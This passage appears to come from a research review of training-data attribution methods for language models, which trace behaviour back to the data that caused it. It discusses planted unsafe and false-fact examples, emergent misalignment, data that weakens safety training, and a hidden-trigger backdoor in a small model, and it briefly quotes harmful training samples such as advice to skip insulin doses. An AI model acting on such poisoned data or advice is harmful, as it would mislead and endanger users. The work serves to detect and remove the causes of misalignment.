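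TrackStar, the paper's own method, compares the directions of gradients, as LESS does. It first scales down the components that many of the prompts share. The table compares TrackStar with BM25 and Gecko, a model that matches texts by meaning. The methods searched either 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences or all of C4.

| Passages chosen by | Mean reciprocal rank, Wikipedia | Rise in probability, Wikipedia | Mean reciprocal rank, C4 | Rise in probability, C4 |
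|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.41% | 0.687 | 0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.31% | 0.636 | 0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.90% | 0.338 | 2.11% |
| Labels in the dataset (sentences that state the fact) | – | 0.52% | – | – |

BM25 and Gecko were better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had a larger effect on the model, larger even than that of the sentences labelled as stating the fact. For a prompt about where Alemayehu Shumye died, TrackStar's top passage described a different man named Alemayehu, and the model may have guessed Addis Ababa from the first name. Other results look like errors, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded, which was an advertisement for a podcast.

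Measuring influence by training the finished model on a passage for one step favours gradient methods such as TrackStar, because gradient comparisons approximately predict the effect of that step. The step also measures how sensitive the finished model is to the passage, which may differ from what the passage contributed during training. Chang and colleagues used a single step because repeating pretraining was too expensive.

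They also found that the number of candidates can greatly change the result. TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when each fact came with 300 wrong sentences, and 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. They attributed most of this drop to details of how TRAK computes its gradients and to the lack of a correction for their length, neither of which had mattered much in the smaller test.

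### Recovering planted examples

In a planted-data test, researchers mix a few distinctive examples with many ordinary ones, train a model on the mixture, and check whether a method ranks the distinctive examples first. Because they planted those examples, they know which ones the method should find. Some experiments on emergent misalignment use this design.

The *DATE-LM* benchmark includes tests of this kind on three models: Pythia-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B. For one test, the team added 66 to 97 unsafe examples to 10,000 ordinary conversations, and gave each method 10 to 30 similar unsafe examples to compare with the data. In a harder version, the ordinary data also contained safe refusals of harmful requests.

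In another test, which uses false facts, the team chose 20 common answers, such as "Italy", and replaced each with a wrong one in half of the training examples that had that answer. The model learned, for example, that the cheese caciocavallo comes from Canada. The team then tested whether the methods could trace the model's false answers to the altered examples. It also ran a version of Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark, in which the facts are true and the wording often overlaps.

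The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B. WildGuard is a language model trained to recognise unsafe text. For unsafe examples, the measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every unsafe example ranks above all the others and about 0.01 for a random ranking. For facts, the measure is the share of correct examples ranked in the top 50.

| Test | BM25 | Activation similarity | Gradient cosine similarity | LESS | WildGuard |
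|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe examples | – | 0.989 | 0.567 | 0.627 | 0.827 |
| Unsafe examples, with refusals added | – | 0.585 | 0.442 | 0.372 | 0.817 |
| False facts | 0.313 | 0.625 | 0.626 | 0.491 | – |
| True facts with overlapping wording | 0.866 | 0.370 | 0.257 | 0.036 | – |

BM25 performs much better than the other methods on true facts but worse than all of them on false ones. The refusals made both the activation method and the gradient methods much less accurate but barely affected WildGuard. *DATE-LM* concludes that attribution methods confuse examples that are similar in style but different in intent.

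The false-fact test has a bias of its own. All the altered examples for a given answer contain the same wrong answer, so a method can do well just by matching answers. For instance, an altered example about cheese that contains "Canada" can count as a correct source for the model's claim that an Italian businessman died in Canada. Akyürek and colleagues had already noticed that attribution methods tend to pick examples with the same answer as the query.

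A more general problem is that these tests count any planted example as correct, whether or not it changed the model. WildGuard's success therefore shows only that it can recognise unsafe text. And if an ordinary conversation made the model more harmful, a method would score lower for ranking it highly.

The planted unsafe examples also resemble the behaviour they cause, so this test does not cover causes unlike the behaviour, where gradient methods should have their greatest advantage.

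The choice of target matters even more. In the main test, the methods compared the training data with held-out examples from the same source as the planted ones. When the team instead used Pythia-1B's own unsafe responses as targets, LESS's score fell from 1.000 to 0.002 on unsafe examples from the JailbreakBench dataset, and from 0.724 to 0.006 on those from the XSTest dataset. Both scores are no better than a random ranking, and the other gradient methods did equally badly. The team attributes this to noisy gradients.

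Someone investigating a real incident usually has only the model's own responses, so the main results probably overstate how well the methods work in such cases. The failure may not extend to short answers, since gradient methods traced the false facts the models had learned to state.

### Deleting examples and training again

In a remove-and-retrain test, such as the one Xiao and Aranguri ran on OLMo 2, the behaviour might decrease no matter which examples are removed, because the new model trained on less data or because training is partly random.

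Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests. Retraining it without the 1,000 examples that a method ranks highest lowers the rate to 7%, while retraining it without 1,000 random examples lowers it to 8.5%. We should credit the method with only the 1.5-point difference between these results, rather than the full 3-point fall from 10%.

Even that effect may be due to chance. If the rate varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points, about as large as the effect. With five runs of each kind, the standard error falls to 0.6. Sampling more answers from the same two models doesn't reduce this error, because it only measures each model more precisely. Ruis and colleagues used both a random-removal baseline and repeated training runs in their reading-comprehension test.

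*DATE-LM* deleted the 30 training examples that each method ranked as most unsafe, retrained the models, and had GPT-4o judge their responses. The table shows the percentage of responses that got the worst possible rating in the JailbreakBench test, where the training data contained 70 unsafe examples. GradSafe is a detector that compares gradients with those of known unsafe text.

| Training data | Pythia-1B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
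|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 38.7 | 52.7 | 60.0 |
| 30 deleted by activation similarity | 45.3 | 54.0 | 74.0 |
| 30 deleted by GradSafe | 44.7 | 48.0 | 70.0 |
| 30 deleted by WildGuard | 48.0 | 49.3 | 58.7 |
| 30 deleted by LESS | 42.0 | 47.3 | 55.3 |
| No unsafe examples | 33.3 | 47.3 | 56.0 |

Several of these deletions seem to have made the models less safe. On Llama-3.1-8B, activation similarity had ranked the unsafe examples almost perfectly, so nearly all of the 30 examples deleted using its ranking must have been unsafe. Yet the rate of harmful responses rose by 14 percentage points. Removing unsafe examples has no obvious way of causing this, so chance is a more likely explanation. The percentages come from five sets of responses by a single trained model, so they don't measure how much the rate varies between training runs. The results also don't include random removal for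 comparison.

There is still some evidence in favour of LESS. Across three models and three sources of unsafe data, removing the examples it selected gave the lowest rate of harmful responses of any method in all nine cases, and a lower rate than the full data in eight. This would be unlikely if the methods were equally good. However, WildGuard was better than LESS on average at finding the unsafe examples, so this test and the planted-data test favour different methods.

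In one case, the model gave fewer harmful responses after LESS's deletions (22.7%) than a model trained on no unsafe examples (32.0%). This could be chance again, or LESS may have removed some ordinary conversations that made the model more compliant.

The results on facts have another problem. The team tested the retrained models only on prompts to which the original model had given the same false answer five times out of five, so the rate of these false answers started at 100% by design. A model retrained on exactly the same data would probably answer some of these prompts differently, so the rate would fall even if nothing were deleted. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 1% after deleting the top ten examples per answer by gradient cosine similarity, 20% with activation similarity, 23% with LESS, 27% with BM25 and 33% with the gradient dot product. The 1% rate is so far below the others that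 chance is unlikely to explain it, but the other rates are harder to interpret.

For the true facts, LESS placed only 4% of the correct examples in its top 50, compared with 87% for BM25. Yet Llama-3.1-8B stated fewer of the facts after LESS's deletions (29%) than after BM25's (39%). *DATE-LM* interprets this as a sign that LESS finds influential examples that do not state the fact. If so, the result would be evidence from actual retraining for Chang and colleagues' distinction. But LESS ranked so few of the correct examples highly that its deletions may have been close to random. Only a random-removal baseline could show whether random deletions would produce a similar fall.

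The baseline should also match the deletion as closely as possible. If a method's top examples are unusually long, deleting them removes more text than deleting the same number at random. If they all come from one source, deleting random examples from that source is a stricter comparison. Testing the retrained model's general ability also helps, since a model that has become worse at everything may show less of the behaviour for that reason alone.

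Deleting examples may fail to reduce the behaviour even if they contributed to it, because near-copies may remain in the training data.

### Choosing data for a new training run

Researchers also test attribution methods on selecting training data, the task LESS was designed for. However, good results on this task do not show what caused a model's existing behaviour.

*DATE-LM* used each method to select 100,000 of a million web documents for further training of a 1-billion-parameter model. When training started from the later of two checkpoints, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 49.8% with random documents, 50.2% with activation similarity, and 50.3% with either BM25 or gradient cosine similarity. A classifier that rates documents' educational value gave the best result, 50.6%. The gradient method took an estimated 11 times as much computation as random selection.

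The July 2025 version of *DATE-LM* reports that a new training seed changes the average by no more than 0.1 points, so the gains over random selection are small but probably real. They may still be slightly too high, because *DATE-LM* tried up to four levels of random noise in every method's scores, to make the selected documents more varied, and reported each method's best result. Random selection had no such setting to tune. With the wrong amount of noise, some attribution methods did worse than random selection.

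The team concludes that no method is best at every task and that results depend on how the evaluation is set up. Its results support this, but they may understate what some gradient methods can do. The team used one checkpoint for LESS instead of several, and left EK-FAC out of the tests on Llama-3.1-8B because it needed too much memory. Liu and colleagues have since run EK-FAC on much larger models by compressing the gradients. The benchmark has a public leaderboard where researchers can submit results for new methods.

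The fine-tuning results show again why one random baseline is not enough. Each method chose 10,000 of 200,000 examples to improve Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Three random selections gave accuracies of 59.4%, 60.2% and 60.9%, and LESS gave 60.0%. With only one random selection, the team could have reported that LESS was 0.6 points better than random or 0.9 points worse, depending on which selection they had.

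## Whether gradients respond to content or to format

Xia and colleagues claim that LESS selects examples for the reasoning they require, and illustrate this with a Bengali question from TyDiQA, a test in which a model answers questions about a passage in one of nine languages. BM25 and a method that compares activations both chose Bengali examples of different tasks, such as detecting hate speech. LESS chose an English example of answering a question about a passage.

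The gradients evidently matched examples despite the difference in language. But answers taken from a passage also tend to look alike, because most of them are short phrases. Answers also share a format within each of the three tests that Xia and colleagues used as targets. They are single letters in MMLU, short phrases in TyDiQA and step-by-step reasoning in BBH, a collection of hard reasoning problems. For these targets, matching by skill and matching by answer format would select many of the same training examples.

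If a model's harmful answers are all numbered lists, a gradient method might rank a training example highly because the example encourages harmful advice or because it encourages numbered lists.

### Crossing tasks with answer formats

Putting the same question in several formats can separate the two explanations. The answer to a question about the capital of France might be "B" if the model chooses from four options, or "True" if it judges a statement. If gradients follow content, these two versions should have similar gradients, and a multiple-choice maths question with the answer "B" should have a different gradient. If gradients follow format, the maths question's gradient should resemble that of the multiple-choice geography question, and the gradients of the two geography versions should have little in common.

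Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* with five sets of questions: TriviaQA (general knowledge), SQuAD (reading comprehension), GSM8K (school mathematics), ARC-Challenge (science) and CRUXEval (predicting the output of computer code). They rewrote each set in seven answer formats, which gave them 35 datasets. The answer is a judgement in two of the formats (True/False or Yes/No), a choice between labelled options in four (A–D, a–d, W–Z or 1–4), and JSON, a structured data format, in one.

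For 64 examples from each dataset, they computed the gradient of the loss on the answer alone. They left out the weights that turn tokens into vectors and back, so that two answers would not seem similar just because they shared a token such as "B". They then averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs of examples from two datasets, A and B. Individual gradients are noisy, and noisier in some datasets than in others, so they corrected the average c(A, B) for how well the gradients within each dataset agree:

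corrected similarity = c(A, B) / √(c(A, A) × c(B, B)).

For example, if the average is 0.08 between the datasets, 0.25 within A and 0.16 within B, the corrected similarity is 0.08 / 0.2 = 0.4.

| Datasets compared | Expected if gradients follow content | Expected if gradients follow format | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question set, different kind of answer format | High | Near 0 | About 0.0 |
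| Different question sets, same kind of answer format | Near 0 | High | About 0.4 |
| Different question sets and kinds of answer format | Near 0 | Near 0 | −0.001 on average |

These results are averages over eight models from four families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Format also mattered more than task at ten checkpoints each from OLMo's and Pythia's pretraining, and after OLMo's SFT and DPO stages.

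This is strong evidence against the idea that gradients mainly reflect the type of task. It is weaker evidence about content in general, because the average covers 4,096 pairs of examples, and at most 64 of those match a question with its own rewritten version. Even if those few had very similar gradients, the average would barely change. The test therefore does not show whether a fact's gradient stays similar when the format changes. TracIn's perfect score on invented facts suggests that gradients can be used to identify a fact when the format stays the same.

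Gradients may also respond to content when the format is the same. If they reflected only format, two question sets in the same format would have a corrected similarity near 1, but the average was about 0.4. Part of that gap may still come from format, since the average counts pairs such as A–D and 1–4 as the same kind of format.

The answers were also very short. When the whole answer is "B", much of what a model can learn from the example is to reply with a letter, which may not be true of several paragraphs of harmful advice. Kim and colleagues also compared plain gradients, without curvature. If much of the training data pushes the model towards one format, a curvature correction might shrink that part of the gradient. Kim and colleagues accept that the abstract influences reported by Grosse and colleagues and by Ruis and colleagues are a separate matter, because those studies traced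 a model's answers to pretraining documents.

### The examples that LESS chose

Kim and colleagues also examined Xia and colleagues' published selections, which contain the top 5% of about 270,000 examples for each target. They sorted the examples by answer format with a simple program, which agreed with their own labels on 27 of 30 test cases. Letter answers were 3.7 times as common in the MMLU selection as in the full data, step-by-step reasoning was 2.4 times as common in the BBH selection, and short answers were 1.9 times as common in the TyDiQA selection. Long answers were a fifth as common in the MMLU selection as in the full data.

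So LESS favoured the target's format, but format was far from its only criterion. It selected 5% of all examples, so a ratio of 3.7 means it selected about 18% of those with letter answers. Only 0.9% of the full data, or roughly 2,400 examples, had letter answers. A ranking by answer format alone would have included all of them in the 13,533 examples it selected.

Content may also partly explain the preference for letter answers. Kim and colleagues did not rewrite these examples, and multiple-choice questions in the training data are probably closer to MMLU in subject as well as in format.

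### Agreement with word matching

Ordinary web text has no fixed answer format, so gradients that responded only to format would be unlikely to favour documents on the same subject as a model's answer. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) compares influence rankings with similarity rankings on such text. The researchers had six models, with up to 1.7 billion parameters, complete 100 prompts such as "To open the locked door, you'll need". For each completed prompt, they ranked 100,000 web documents by EK-FAC influence and by BM25 text similarity.

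On the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the two top-100 lists shared 11% of their documents, compared with the 0.1% expected by chance. With plain gradients instead of EK-FAC, the overlap was only 1%. The other five models gave similar results.

EK-FAC's top 1,000 documents included 34% of BM25's top 100, while BM25's top 1,000 included 28% of EK-FAC's top 100. The gap was wider in the top 20,000, where EK-FAC's list contained about 80% of BM25's top 100 and BM25's list contained about 65% of EK-FAC's. Documents that share many words with an answer therefore tend to get high influence scores, but many high-scoring documents share few words with it.

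The agreement between the BM25 and EK-FAC rankings also depended on the prompt. For "Renewable energy sources include", their top three documents matched closely. For "If you look closely, you will notice", which has no definite subject, the top three had nothing in common. For the prompt about a locked door, BM25 gave third place to a document about Scrum, a way of organising software projects, which EK-FAC ranked 9,772nd.

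These results count against the view that gradients respond only to format, at least for EK-FAC on pretraining text. They don't show that gradients respond to skills, because shared words are also a surface feature. Anders and colleagues did not retrain any model, so it is unclear which ranking was right where the two disagreed. Like Berdoz and colleagues, they ranked by the size of the effect, regardless of its direction.

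Anders and colleagues suggest saving computation by using BM25 to shortlist documents and ranking only those by influence, much as Grosse and colleagues did with their word filter. But according to Anders and colleagues' own figures, a shortlist of 1,000 documents would leave out 72% of the 100 that EK-FAC ranks highest.

### When matching the format is not a mistake

Kim and colleagues accept that training on examples in the target's format often improves test scores, and they do not dispute the gains that Xia and colleagues measured. They object to the claim that LESS finds examples that use the same skill as the target. If training on an example makes the target answer more probable only by teaching the model to reply with a single letter, the gradients have still predicted the effect correctly.

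An experiment in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* supports this defence. The team sorted candidate training examples into ten bands by their similarity to a target task, and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each band. When they measured similarity with LESS's gradients, the loss on the target examples rose steadily from the most similar band to the least similar. With activations or text embeddings (vectors that represent a text's meaning), the relationship was weak or inconsistent. So gradient similarity predicts how training affects the loss, whatever features of the text the gradients respond to.

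In the most similar band, however, the examples chosen with text embeddings gave better test scores than those chosen by LESS on four of five tasks, despite a much higher loss. Format could explain this, since a model that learns to answer in the expected format lowers its loss without getting more answers right. The team did not test this explanation. But when they selected 500 to 10,000 examples from the full set of candidates, LESS was clearly best on three of the five tasks.

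Xia and colleagues report another result that fits the format explanation. They used gradients from a model with only 14 million parameters to select useful training data for much larger models, although the small model could not do the target task itself. Its gradients more likely reflected the format of the answers than a skill it lacked.

Format may be the real cause of a harmful behaviour, as the formatting instructions in the OLMo case suggest. Kim and colleagues also cite 2024 work by He, Xia and Henderson on harmless-looking data that weakens a model's safety training. In that work, the examples whose gradients best matched harmful data were lists, bullet points and maths questions. A model that learns to start every answer with a bullet point could become less likely to start with a refusal, so an investigator who dismissed these examples as errors might miss the cause.

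### Correcting for wording and layout

In *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, Gu, Pang and Shen (2026) try to make gradient scores less sensitive to surface details. Their method, CIGA, uses gradients from a single layer of the model.

1. Fine-tune the model briefly on a random 5% of the data, as LESS does, and save one checkpoint.
2. Write five versions of each target example that differ only in the wording or layout of the prompt. For instance, one version of a maths problem asks for an "Answer" and another for a "Solution".
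3. For each layer, compute the weight update that each version would cause. Let μ be the average length of these updates and σ their spread across versions of the same example. Put both quantities on a common scale across layers, and choose the layer with the highest value of μ − 0.7σ. Its updates are large but change little when the wording changes.
4. Rank the training examples by the cosine similarity of their gradients to the target gradients in that layer.
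5. Rank them again by similarity of meaning, using a separate text-embedding model, and combine the two ranks into one score:

(1 − β) / (60 + gradient rank) + β / (60 + meaning rank).

The weight β is larger when rewording an example changes its gradient a lot compared with how much gradients differ between examples. It is smaller when the top candidates by meaning are very close to the targets, because relying on meaning would make the selection too narrow. With β = 0.5, an example ranked 20th on both lists scores 0.0125 and beats one ranked 1st by gradient and 100th by meaning, which scores 0.0113.

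To measure consistency, Gu and colleagues selected the top 5% of the training data separately for each of the five versions. They then divided the number of examples that two selections had in common by the number that appeared in either. The table gives the averages as percentages. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose a sensible ending for a passage.

| Model and target | LESS | TracIn | CIGA |
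|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, average of five tasks | 48.2 | 49.1 | 58.3 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, HellaSwag | 22.6 | 28.2 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, average of five tasks | 40.0 | 35.7 | 48.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 13.3 | 17.8 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, TyDiQA | 62.8 | 37.3 | 50.0 |

With Qwen3 and GSM8K, rewording the prompt replaced about three quarters of the examples LESS chose. CIGA was more consistent on average, though LESS did better on TyDiQA with Qwen3. CIGA without the ranking by meaning still averaged 56.4 and 47.0 on the two models, so most of the improvement came from using a single layer.

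Models trained on CIGA's selections scored on average 2.1 points higher on tests than those trained on random selections for LLaMA-2 and 1.0 point higher for Qwen3, compared with 0.7 and 0.6 for LESS. On Qwen3, CIGA's advantage over LESS was not statistically significant. CIGA also cut computation from 74 GPU hours to 21, mainly because it uses one checkpoint instead of four.

The consistency test favours CIGA somewhat, since Gu and colleagues appear to have chosen the layer using the same five versions. A bigger limitation is that every version keeps the original answer, so CIGA corrects for the wording and layout of the prompt but not for the format of the answer, which Kim and colleagues found that gradients follow. Gu and colleagues suggest that later layers are more closely tied to output format, so using a middle layer might also reduce the effect of answer format, but they did not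 test this.

An example from Gu and colleagues does not settle whether gradients respond to content or to format. For a logic problem with a step-by-step solution, LESS, TracIn and CIGA all selected conversations about the same puzzle, about measuring water with two jugs. Gu and colleagues prefer CIGA's selection because it explains the solution step by step, but the target answer has the same format.

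Such a correction could also hide a real cause. If someone investigating the OLMo behaviour treated the formatting instructions as irrelevant wording and varied them, CIGA would favour a layer that responds little to them, even if they caused the behaviour.

### Checking a ranking for format

When all the examples of a behaviour share a format, a high gradient score is evidence that training on an example makes those particular answers more probable, but it cannot show whether the example's content or its format is responsible. The ranking alone is therefore not enough to conclude that the top examples teach harmful intentions, or to dismiss them as irrelevant because they look harmless.

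An investigator can check what the ranking responds to by changing the target answers and ranking the training data again:

1. Rewrite the target answers in another format without changing their meaning, for instance by turning numbered lists into paragraphs. Leave the prompts alone, in case something in them triggers the behaviour.
2. Rank the training data against the rewritten answers, and count how many of the original top 100 examples are still in the top 100.
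3. Do the same with answers reworded in their original format. Gu and colleagues' results show that even small changes can alter a ranking considerably, so this gives a baseline.
4. Do the same with harmless answers on unrelated subjects in the original format.

Suppose 65 of the original top 100 remain after rewording, 10 after the change of format, and 55 with the unrelated harmless answers. The ranking then depends mostly on format. If instead 60 remain after the change of format and only 5 with the harmless answers, it depends mostly on content.

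The check takes little extra computation because the training examples' gradients can be reused. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, computing those gradients took 48 GPU hours, but choosing data for a new target took less than a minute. The rewritten answers should still be ones the model could plausibly give, since the choice of target examples greatly affected the results in *DATE-LM*. Concept Influence may depend less on format because it does not rely on a single target answer.

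Examples that drop out of the ranking when the format changes may still have caused the behaviour, particularly if it occurs only in the original format. Only removing those examples and retraining the model could show whether they did.

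## Tests with planted harmful data

In *DATE-LM*'s tests on Llama-3.1-8B, activation similarity found planted unsafe examples much more accurately than gradient methods did. It also takes less computation, because activations require only a forward pass through the model, while gradients also require a backward pass. The extra computation is worthwhile only if gradients find harmful examples that activations miss.

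In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary influence functions, two activation-based scores and a new gradient method of the same name on fine-tuning data that was half harmful. An influence function usually takes a harmful answer as its target. Concept Influence and the activation-based scores instead use a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait, such as "evil".

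Kowal and colleagues replaced the answer for two reasons. No single answer can represent a trait like sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An answer also contains words and subjects unrelated to the trait, and an influence function counts a training example's effect on those too.

### Persona vectors

The directions come from *Persona Vectors* (2025) by Chen and colleagues. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) recounts, they prompted a model to show a trait (evil, sycophancy or hallucination) and then to suppress it, and compared its activations in the two cases. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. Chen and colleagues also used the vectors to identify fine-tuning data that would give a model the trait.

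Such a direction could plausibly work for emergent misalignment. According to *Where is the Mind?*, fine-tuning on insecure code shifts a model along an "evil" direction it already has, because this lowers the loss more efficiently than learning only to write insecure code. If so, harmful examples on very different subjects would have a common effect, which one direction could measure.

### From gradients to activations

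Let a(x) be the activations at one layer when the model reads text x, and let v be the persona vector at that layer. The dot product vᵀa(x) measures how strongly the text activates the trait. Kowal and colleagues start from this quantity and derive the two activation-based scores by omitting parts of the calculation.

1. Use vᵀa(x) as the function f in the influence formula, where x is a test text, such as an evil answer the model wrote. Giving training example z slightly more weight changes vᵀa(x) at the rate −∇(vᵀa(x))ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z). This is the Concept Influence score. A positive score predicts that training on z strengthens the trait. (The printed formula omits the minus sign.)
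2. Let J(x) be the matrix of rates at which each activation on x changes as each weight changes. By the chain rule, ∇(vᵀa(x)) = J(x)ᵀv. In the same way, ∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀg(z), where g(z) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations on z. Weights in later layers also affect the loss, but they don't affect vᵀa(x), so they drop out in the next step.
3. Ignore curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. The score becomes −vᵀM g(z), where M = J(x)J(z)ᵀ.
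4. Replace M with the identity matrix too. The score is now −vᵀg(z), which no longer depends on the test text or on gradients with respect to the weights.
5. The vector −g(z) is the direction in which the activations would have to move to make the training response more probable. Replace it with the activations on the training response minus the activations on the response the model would have written itself. This gives Chen and colleagues' projection difference, vᵀ[a(training response) − a(own response)].
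6. Leave out the model's own response. What remains, vᵀa(training response), is the vector filter.

Step 5 is the least rigorous. If the model is already certain of the training response, the gradient and the difference in activations are both close to zero, but in other cases they may not point in the same direction. The derivation therefore shows how the methods are related, but not that they will rank examples alike.

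Step 4 discards the most information because it drops M, which measures how much a change in the activations on the training text carries over to the test text. Suppose training on a flawed maths solution pushes the activations on that solution 2 units along the evil direction, and training on a hateful opinion pushes the activations on that opinion 1 unit. Without M, the maths solution ranks first. But if only a tenth of its push carries over to a test question about revenge, while all of the opinion's push does, the real effects are 0.2 for the maths solution and 1 for the opinion. The activation-based scores ignore this difference, so they should do worst when the harmful data are unlike the test questions.

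Step 6 causes a different error. Suppose response A measures 5 along the evil direction, and the model's own response to the same prompt would measure 4.8. Response B measures 3, and the model's own would measure 0. The vector filter ranks A first, although A teaches the model little that it doesn't already do. Projection difference subtracts the model's own measurement, which gives A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 3, so it ranks B first. Xiao and Aranguri's method for preference pairs is similar but uses the rejected response in place of the model's own.

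### Four half-harmful datasets

Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B with LoRA for one epoch on each of four datasets. Half of each dataset was benign, and the other half was extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or flawed solutions to GSM8K maths problems, depending on the dataset. One of the medical answers suggests that a diabetic skip every third dose of insulin. One of the maths solutions contains a mistake that doesn't look malicious. It treats "half as many clips" as twice as many, which gives 144 instead of 72.

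An LLM judge scored the fine-tuned models' answers for evil and for sycophancy from 0 to 100. The two gradient methods used the highest-scoring answers as their test texts. Using only the top answer or averaging over the top five made little difference. Kowal and colleagues ranked the training data with each method, removed examples from the top or the bottom of the ranking, and trained again. Comparing equal removals from the two ends controls for the size of the remaining data.

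Removing the top-ranked examples generally reduced the trait substantially. Training on only the top 10–20% could make a model much more evil than training on the whole dataset. For insecure code, Kowal and colleagues report an evil score of roughly 1 after training on the whole dataset and around 10 after training on the selected subset.

The table compares the methods. The first column of results covers opinions and medical advice, which are fairly close to the evaluation questions, and the second covers insecure code and maths, which are not.

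| Model and trait | Opinions and medical advice | Insecure code and flawed maths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, evil | Concept Influence was best, and both activation-based scores beat influence functions | Concept Influence was best. On maths, projection difference was less reliable than influence functions, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely |
| Qwen, sycophancy | Projection difference was best, and Concept Influence beat influence functions | Projection difference and Concept Influence beat influence functions |
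| Llama, evil | Influence functions did worse than the methods that use a direction | The same, though insecure code did not misalign Llama |
| Llama, sycophancy | Influence functions did worse than the methods that use a direction, and the vector filter did especially well | Influence functions did worse than the methods that use a direction |

Because the vector filter ignores M, its failure on maths is expected. Kowal and colleagues conclude that gradient methods are more robust when the training data differ greatly from the evaluation, and that activation-based scores are often good enough when the two are similar.

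The evidence for the first half of that conclusion comes mainly from tests of the evil trait in Qwen. For sycophancy in the same model, projection difference outperformed influence functions even on code and maths. On Llama, influence functions generally ranked last. The results support Concept Influence more than they support gradient methods as a group.

It is also unclear how much of Concept Influence's advantage comes from gradients. It uses the fine-tuned model and that model's answers to the evaluation questions, either of which could help it, while the activation-based scores use only the model from before fine-tuning. Kowal and colleagues call for a more systematic comparison of the original and fine-tuned models across all the methods.

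Influence functions had their own disadvantage, because the directions and the judge both follow Chen and colleagues' setup. Methods that use a direction therefore start with something close to the judge's definition of evil, while an influence function has to derive it from one to five answers.

### Computing time and agreement

Kowal and colleagues timed each method on 1,000 examples from the opinions dataset.

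| Method | Seconds | Speed relative to influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Vector filter | 57 | 20.4 times as fast |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2 times as fast |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | About the same |
| Influence functions | 1,161 | – |

The figures for the two gradient methods exclude the curvature step, so the real gap is wider, at least for the first behaviour investigated. Projection difference is slower than the vector filter because the model must write its own response to every training prompt. At these speeds, scoring one response from each of OLMo's preference pairs would take about 6 hours with the vector filter and 5 days with influence functions.

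Rankings from the three methods that use a direction generally agreed more with one another than the activation-based rankings agreed with those from influence functions. Concept Influence and influence functions both use gradients and curvature, but their rankings had correlations of only 0.37 to 0.45, except on medical advice. So the choice of target seems to affect the ranking at least as much as the choice between gradients and activations.

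Kowal and colleagues also looked at what the influential examples had in common. They grouped the opinions data with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into features that often correspond to recognisable subjects. They then traced one answer from the fine-tuned Qwen model. Asked about revenge, the model had recommended an illegal weapon and also mentioned identity checks, privacy and free-speech laws. Influence functions gave the highest scores to groups about legal terms, tax relief and food, while Concept Influence gave them to groups about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

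The highest score for a group was nearly 2,000 times larger under Concept Influence, but that ratio means little because Concept Influence measures changes in a trait's activation, while the other method measures changes in loss. Retraining gives better evidence. When Kowal and colleagues removed whole groups of examples instead of single ones, choosing the groups with Concept Influence changed the evil score more in both directions. The difference was largest when they removed between 25% and 80% of the data.

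All of this requires a direction for the behaviour, which an investigator may not have. Kowal and colleagues found a direction without knowing the behaviour in advance. They trained a 33-million-parameter story-writing model to produce hostile text whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, then looked for features that emerged only when both the model and the data contained the trigger behaviour. Using such features as the target, they ranked the training examples with an area under the precision-recall curve of up to 0.946. However, a hidden trigger in a tiny model is much simpler than emergent misalignment.

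### Filtering a real dataset

Datasets are rarely half harmful, so Kowal and colleagues also tried the methods on OpenAssistant Conversations (OASST1), a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. About 2–3% of it is toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Base on the English part, choosing this older model because Qwen2.5 already followed instructions well without fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on all the data raised the model's score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67, but it also raised the evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. The researchers then ranked the examples by their estimated contribution to evil and trained only on the safest. Training on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same MTBench score but an evil score of only 0.8, the best result of any method. Concept Influence did slightly worse than influence functions when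 the researchers kept very little data, though the difference was within the margin of error, and better when they kept more than 10%.

The method that needed the least compute did best on the most realistic data. This fits the earlier pattern, since toxic conversations are probably closer to the evaluation questions than flawed maths is. But Kowal and colleagues found that safety got worse as they trained on more data, so some of the drop in the evil score from 2.3 to 0.8 may come from training on less. The fair comparison is with a random 5% of the conversations, not the full dataset. The starting score of 2.3 out of 100 was also low, so there was little harm to trace.

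### Gradients with respect to activations

A gradient method doesn't have to use the weights. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, compute gradients with respect to activations instead, in a method they call representation gradient tracing (RepT). The same team had earlier found that influence functions do poorly on language models. RepT works as follows:

1. Choose a layer by running a small sample of text through the model and finding where the activations differ most from those of the layer before. If no layer stands out, use the last one.
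2. For each training example, take the activations at the last token of the prompt. These summarise what the model has read just before it starts to answer.
3. Take the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the response. This describes how the activations would have to change for the model to begin the response. It is similar to g(z) in the derivation of projection difference.
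4. Join the two vectors into one, do the same for the harmful test answer, and score the training example by the cosine similarity of the two results.

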